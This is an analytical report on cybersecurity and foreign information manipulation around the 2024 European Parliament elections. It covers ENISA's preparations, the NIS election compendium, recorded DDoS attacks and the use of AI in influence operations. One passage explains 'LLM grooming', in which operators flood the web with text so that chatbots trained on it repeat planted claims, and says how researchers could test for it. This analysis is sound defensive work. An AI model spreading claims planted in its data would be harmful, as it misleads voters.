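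The European Strategic Autonomy Monitor (2026), a policy briefing, reports that 27% of the year's 540 incidents, or about 146, involved AI-generated content, including synthetic audio and manipulated video. That is far more than a handful of famous deepfakes. It supports ENISA's statement that manipulation sets use AI, although the two bodies cooperate on these reports and are probably not independent sources.

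The 27% is the share of incidents in which AI-generated content appeared, so one synthetic voice-over could count as much as a fully automated campaign. The figure may also be too low, because analysts can sometimes recognise a cloned voice by its flaws but may be unable to tell a competent AI-written article from a human-written one.

Like the phishing statistic, this one was exaggerated when it was repeated. The 540 incidents cover all kinds of foreign manipulation, as CHOICE's *Europe’s Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* also reports. But the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) describes them all as involving AI and says that they had tripled from 180 the year before. The supposed tripling is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in AI use.

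The EEAS's findings on how AI helps attackers are mostly about cost. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), the EEAS's previous report, from March 2025, found that generative AI makes it easier and cheaper to run or automate operations, including producing content. A section on Chinese operations in the 2026 report is headed "Cheap and Fast". This matches the least dramatic of the fears from 2023. EPRS goes further and describes AI-assisted influence campaigns as more persuasive and harder to detect than earlier ones. Incident counts cannot confirm that the campaigns are more persuasive, which would take experiments or data on how audiences reacted.

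Some of these numbers are small. The 6% of incidents that the EEAS attributed to China, for example, is about 32. Some of the unattributed incidents may also be Chinese, but any claim about how Chinese operators typically use AI rests on few known cases.

The EEAS's 2026 report includes a technique that was missing from ENISA's 2023 list of fears. *Dismantling the FIMI House of Cards*, an infographic that the think tank Beyond the Horizon ISSG based on the report, calls it "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. Operators publish large amounts of text online in the hope that AI companies will collect it as training data and that chatbots will later repeat its claims. A website with no human visitors could still be useful to them if the software that gathers training data finds it.

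The technique works only if the text gets into the training data, gets through the developer's filtering and changes the chatbot's answers. Finding the websites shows only that someone published the text. To test whether it influenced a chatbot, researchers would have to ask the model about the planted claims and compare its answers with those of a similar model that had not been trained on them. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, because they seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. They can more easily check chatbots that search the web and cite their sources, but a planted article in those citations shows only that the search found it, not that it was in the training data.

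## Preparing for the 2024 European elections, and what happened

Between 6 and 9 June 2024, about 180 million people voted for the 720 members of the European Parliament. Each member state runs the election under its own procedures and is responsible for its security, so ENISA had no single EU voting system to protect. Voters in most member states mark a paper ballot. ENISA surveyed 41 national authorities in 22 countries and found that they used digital technology mostly for voter registers and for sending and displaying results.

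EU member states depend on one another in European elections. None may publish its results until the polls close in the last country to vote, and a disrupted count in one country could delay the naming of its members of the European Parliament. ENISA's role was to help national authorities rehearse for a crisis, contribute to written guidance and keep the authorities informed about threats.

### The exercise of November 2023

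On 21 November 2023, a month after its public warning about AI, ENISA held EU ELEx 23 with the Commission and the European Parliament's services. This was a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. National electoral and cybersecurity authorities took part, and staff from EU bodies observed. The same three organisers had run the first such exercise before the 2019 elections.

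According to ENISA's *EU cybersecurity exercise*, participants tested their crisis plans against cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. They also practised assessing an incident quickly and coordinating what to tell the public. ENISA published this account on the day of the exercise, so it describes the organisers' aims but gives no results.

An exercise of this kind can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to speak to the press. Election officials can also meet the security specialists they would have to call in an emergency. Only a technical test can show whether a results website would survive a flood of traffic.

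### The election compendium

The main written guidance is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Compendium on Elections Cybersecurity and Resilience* (2024). The group brings together the member states, the Commission and ENISA, and takes its name from the EU's directive on network and information security. It published the first edition in 2018 and an updated one in March 2024. The compendium is not binding, and national authorities can choose whatever suits their own system.

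The group divides an election into four phases and lists threats to each. It arranges its advice by type of activity, such as training or testing, rather than by phase, so the last column of the table shows which phases the advice and the national examples apply to.

| Phase | Examples of threats | Relevant advice or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: voters, parties and candidates register | Attackers delete voter records, or overload a registration site so that a party misses the deadline | Assess the risks, audit the systems, test them under heavy load |
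| Campaign | Attackers take over candidates' accounts, leak documents or deface party websites | Offer parties training and security checks, use two-factor login, explain how to report an incident |
| Voting, counting and publication | Attackers alter totals in transit or overload the results site; a software bug changes a result | Rehearse the whole election with invented data, prepare backup channels, compare digital totals with paper records |
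| Post-vote: audits and lessons | Attackers use hacked government websites to spread false information about the results | Keep the ballots in case of a recount, as Austria does |

The advice on counting is the most concrete because it draws on national practice. In the Netherlands, polling staff count by hand and record the totals on paper. Officials then carry the paper reports to the next level and also send the figures digitally, and the receiving committee checks that the two match. An attacker who changed only the digital figures would create a mismatch. In Austria, only the paper records have legal force, not the figures published on election night, so defacing a results website could cause alarm but could not change who won.

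Political parties are harder to help because many of their staff work on personal devices, and the parties may hesitate to ask the government of the day for assistance. France addressed this by letting the national commission that oversees the presidential campaign decide whether the country's cybersecurity agency could help a candidate after an attack. Only the parties could ask the commission to step in.

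ENISA's *Safeguarding EU elections amidst cybersecurity challenges* announced the 2024 edition and presents the new edition's coverage of FIMI, social media disinformation, AI and deepfakes as a core addition. The new chapter lists ways AI could help, such as answering voters' questions or detecting intrusions. It also lists risks, including more convincing phishing, tampering with AI training data, and synthetic media. It cites a fake recording from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote.

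According to a footnote, the EEAS alone supplied the material for this chapter, and disinformation and social media lie outside the group's mandate. One of the chapter's two case studies is mislabelled. It is headed "Disinformation with a deepfake video", but the video was real and showed Polish police responding to a bomb threat at a polling station. Pro-Russian accounts reposted it with the false claim that bombs had already gone off, which makes it a cheap fake that required no AI.

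### A fake recording on the eve of the vote

A hypothetical case illustrates the limits of the guidance. On the night before an election, a recording spreads in which the head of the election authority seems to tell a colleague that staff have already changed the vote totals in two districts.

An authority that had followed the compendium would belong to a national network that includes the cybersecurity response team, the police, the media regulator and whoever deals with disinformation. The network would have a single contact point, agreed spokespeople and a list of phone numbers in case email failed. Security staff could check whether anyone had broken into the official's accounts. Where the count leaves a paper trail, the authority could explain why nobody could change the totals unnoticed.

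The safeguards include no guidance specific to deepfakes, such as who should analyse a recording, how to ask a platform to label it, or whether a denial would only draw more attention to it. A separate rapid response system covered part of this gap in 2024 by letting fact-checkers and civil society groups that had signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation alert platforms. They sent 18 notifications about the European elections, and the platforms acted on 12.

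The compendium would be much more useful if the attacker instead used the cloned voice to phone a junior employee and ask for a password. It covers fraudulent calls as a form of phishing, mentions voice cloning and recommends training staff to recognise such calls. The group added deepfakes aimed at voters to its list of threats without adding a matching defence, which makes sense given its mandate but leaves a gap in the guidance for election authorities.

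ENISA also produced a checklist to make authorities and other organisations involved in elections more aware of the threats, and sent them threat briefs every two weeks. The briefs could cover attacks that emerged after the compendium was finished in March.

### The forecasts

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers covering the whole EU, assessed the risks before the vote. EDMO's *Systemic vulnerabilities, MIL, disinformation threats* rates cyber threats as a high risk, AI-generated disinformation as medium-high, and problems with counting or voting procedures as low. EDMO thought AI was not yet widely used for disinformation, but that realistic videos of candidates could make disinformation more effective.

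The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) concludes that the elections ran smoothly, without major incidents. This is compatible with EDMO's ratings, which mainly concerned how likely each problem was to occur. Cyberattacks did occur, but they did little damage.

### The recorded cyberattacks

*Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a European Commission memo from October, is the fullest account from the time. Most of the recorded incidents were DDoS attacks by pro-Russian hacktivists. ENISA monitored public sources for 7 to 9 June and found very few attacks, all low-impact, mostly on transport websites, followed by government and healthcare sites. Ireland had the most targets, ahead of Poland and Italy. The most active group, NoName057, briefly disrupted websites in nine member states.

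National authorities reported further cases, which the memo and the European Commission's 2025 staff document record:

| Country | Reported attacks |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Two on the state's private cloud systems, both neutralised |
| Czechia | Three, none of them on election infrastructure |
| Ireland | Several, including one on a voter registration website |
| Netherlands | DDoS attacks on the websites of three political parties and of public transport companies |
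| Spain | DDoS attacks on regional parliaments' webpages; airport websites were also affected |

Five of the almost 60 political parties that answered a survey reported cyber incidents, including a DDoS attack that disrupted one party's website for about eight hours.

Two break-ins before the vote resembled the account hijackings in the 2022 joint study. In April, hackers got into the Czech News Agency's website and published a story about a Ukrainian plot to assassinate Slovakia's newly elected president, Peter Pellegrini. In May, a false dispatch on the Polish Press Agency's website announced that Prime Minister Donald Tusk was calling people up to go to Ukraine. The 2025 staff document dates the Polish case to 1 March, but the news article it cites is from 3 June, which fits the memo's date better. The methods were similar to those of Ghostwriter, a long-running campaign from Belarus and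 Russia, though no government had formally attributed either attack when the memo came out. Both stories could seem credible without AI because they appeared on a national news agency's own website.

### Foreign manipulation and AI

The EEAS detected 42 incidents of Russia-linked FIMI around the elections, with a peak on the voting days. In the Doppelgänger operation, it found 47 invented news outlets and imitations of seven real ones. Over 1,200 posts on X in June matched the operation's pattern and received more than 4 million views. The view count is a poor measure of influence, since one person can account for several views and a fake account for many.

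EDMO estimated that stories about the EU made up 15% of the disinformation its fact-checkers detected in May, up from 5% in January and the highest share since its monitoring began. The volume of disinformation about the EU did not necessarily triple, because its share can also rise when there is less disinformation on other topics.

AI-generated content featured in around 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in the preceding months. A surge in deepfakes during the campaign should have raised this share. Like the EEAS's 27% for 2025, the figure may miss AI-written text, and it also depends on which items fact-checkers chose to examine.

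Researchers also found 131 cases in which political parties in France, Italy and Belgium shared AI-generated material without labelling it. Images from Italy's Lega ran as advertisements that reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's platforms. The parties' unlabelled material was the best-documented use of AI in the campaign, and it was mostly domestic politics. It falls outside the definition of FIMI, and better cybersecurity would not have prevented it.

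Foreign operators also used AI. Doppelgänger's operators bought several OpenAI accounts to write and edit content. Another Russia-linked operation, CopyCop, reportedly spread videos with synthetic faces and voices that impersonated French and EU leaders. Meta judged that AI had made Russian operations only slightly more productive, and OpenAI saw no meaningful audience growth for operations that used its models. Both companies have an interest in reporting that misuse of their products did little harm.

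The European Commission concluded in the memo that, with limited exceptions, highly manipulative deepfakes were not prominent. Simple edits and misleading captions were more common. Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, however, reported that disinformation across member states included deepfake videos that discredited politicians. Both accounts could be true if such videos appeared in many places but seldom reached a large audience. The memo quotes ENISA as saying that some attackers were experimenting with AI, apparently to find out what they could do with it. This is a much weaker claim than the "rise" in ENISA's October 2023 headline.

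Chatbots misled voters even when no attacker was involved. The German fact-checking organisation Correctiv asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT about the elections. None correctly named Germany's leading candidates, and they sometimes invented information or recommended nonexistent Telegram channels.

### Why a quiet election proves little

In its 2025 report, the European Commission says that the measures taken by EU institutions and member states "helped to ensure" a smooth election. The election could also have gone smoothly because nobody tried anything serious, and the outcome fits both explanations about equally well.

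Suppose there was a 90% chance that someone would attempt a serious attack, and that good defences would stop 95% of such attempts. The chance of an election without a major incident would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 95.5%. If the defences were useless but the chance of an attempt was only 5%, the chance of an election without a major incident would be 95%. The lack of a major incident is therefore, on its own, almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

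Of the 25 member states that answered the Commission's survey, 24 said they had tested and audited their systems, which leaves almost no badly prepared countries to compare with the well-prepared ones. The survey also relied on governments' own accounts, and many of them would have tested their systems without the compendium.

The hacktivists' limited aims explain the limited harm from their attacks at least as well as the defences do. The Commission thought they wanted attention rather than lasting damage, and most of their targets in ENISA's data had nothing to do with voting. The attacks that Bulgaria stopped are better evidence that preparation helped, because they targeted a state system and its defences held.

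The compendium has an even better example from Sweden, where a DDoS attack in 2018 made the election authority's website inaccessible for most of election night. The authority strengthened the site, which in 2022 withstood at least three serious attacks around election day. The later attacks may have been weaker, but at least the same system was attacked before and after the improvements. No comparable evidence exists for the effect of ENISA's exercise or briefs on the 2024 vote.

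### Later elections

In December 2024, six months after the European vote, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, which ENISA later linked to AI-driven misinformation. An official from Romania's cybersecurity directorate had co-chaired the group that updated the compendium, so it is unlikely that this happened because Romanian authorities didn't know its advice. Most of that advice is about protecting voter registers, party accounts and vote counts, and a campaign can mislead voters without interfering with any of these.

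The pattern of 2024 continued elsewhere. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, counts eight national elections in the EU and neighbouring countries that attackers targeted during the year. Most involved DDoS attacks by supposed hacktivists who favoured Russia. In its overview of the 2025 *Threat Landscape*, ENISA attributes over 60% of claimed attacks to NoName057(16), the most active group in June 2024, and notes spikes around national elections. Claims are an uncertain guide to damage, because such groups announce attacks to gain publicity.

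Poland's government said in May 2025 that Russia was trying to interfere in its presidential election, according to a Reuters report that the Commission cites. In a March 2026 report, the EEAS said it had found networks and methods in Moldova's presidential election that it later saw again in Armenia, ahead of that country's June 2026 parliamentary election. This is evidence that operators reuse their infrastructure, and it gives defenders something specific to look for. In the same report, the EEAS named eight member states, including Hungary, Sweden and Latvia, where forthcoming elections "may face" similar interference. This forecast came from a sample that EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's website on disinformation, describes as selective.

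### ENISA's role in future elections

The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), written jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief, sets out plans to strengthen free elections and free media. Because it is a policy communication, not a law, it cannot give ENISA new legal powers. The European Parliament's briefing on the plan, also titled *European Democracy Shield* (2025), cites ENISA and the EEAS for the finding that elections are a key target of FIMI.

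Legal change would have to come from the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026. The Commission's announcement, *New measures to strengthen cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), refers to daily cyber and hybrid attacks on essential services and democratic institutions. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, the proposal would replace the 2019 act and give ENISA a larger operational role, including early alerts about cyber threats and support during ransomware attacks. That support could help an election authority if ransomware locked its voter register, but neither it nor the alerts would help much with a fake recording.
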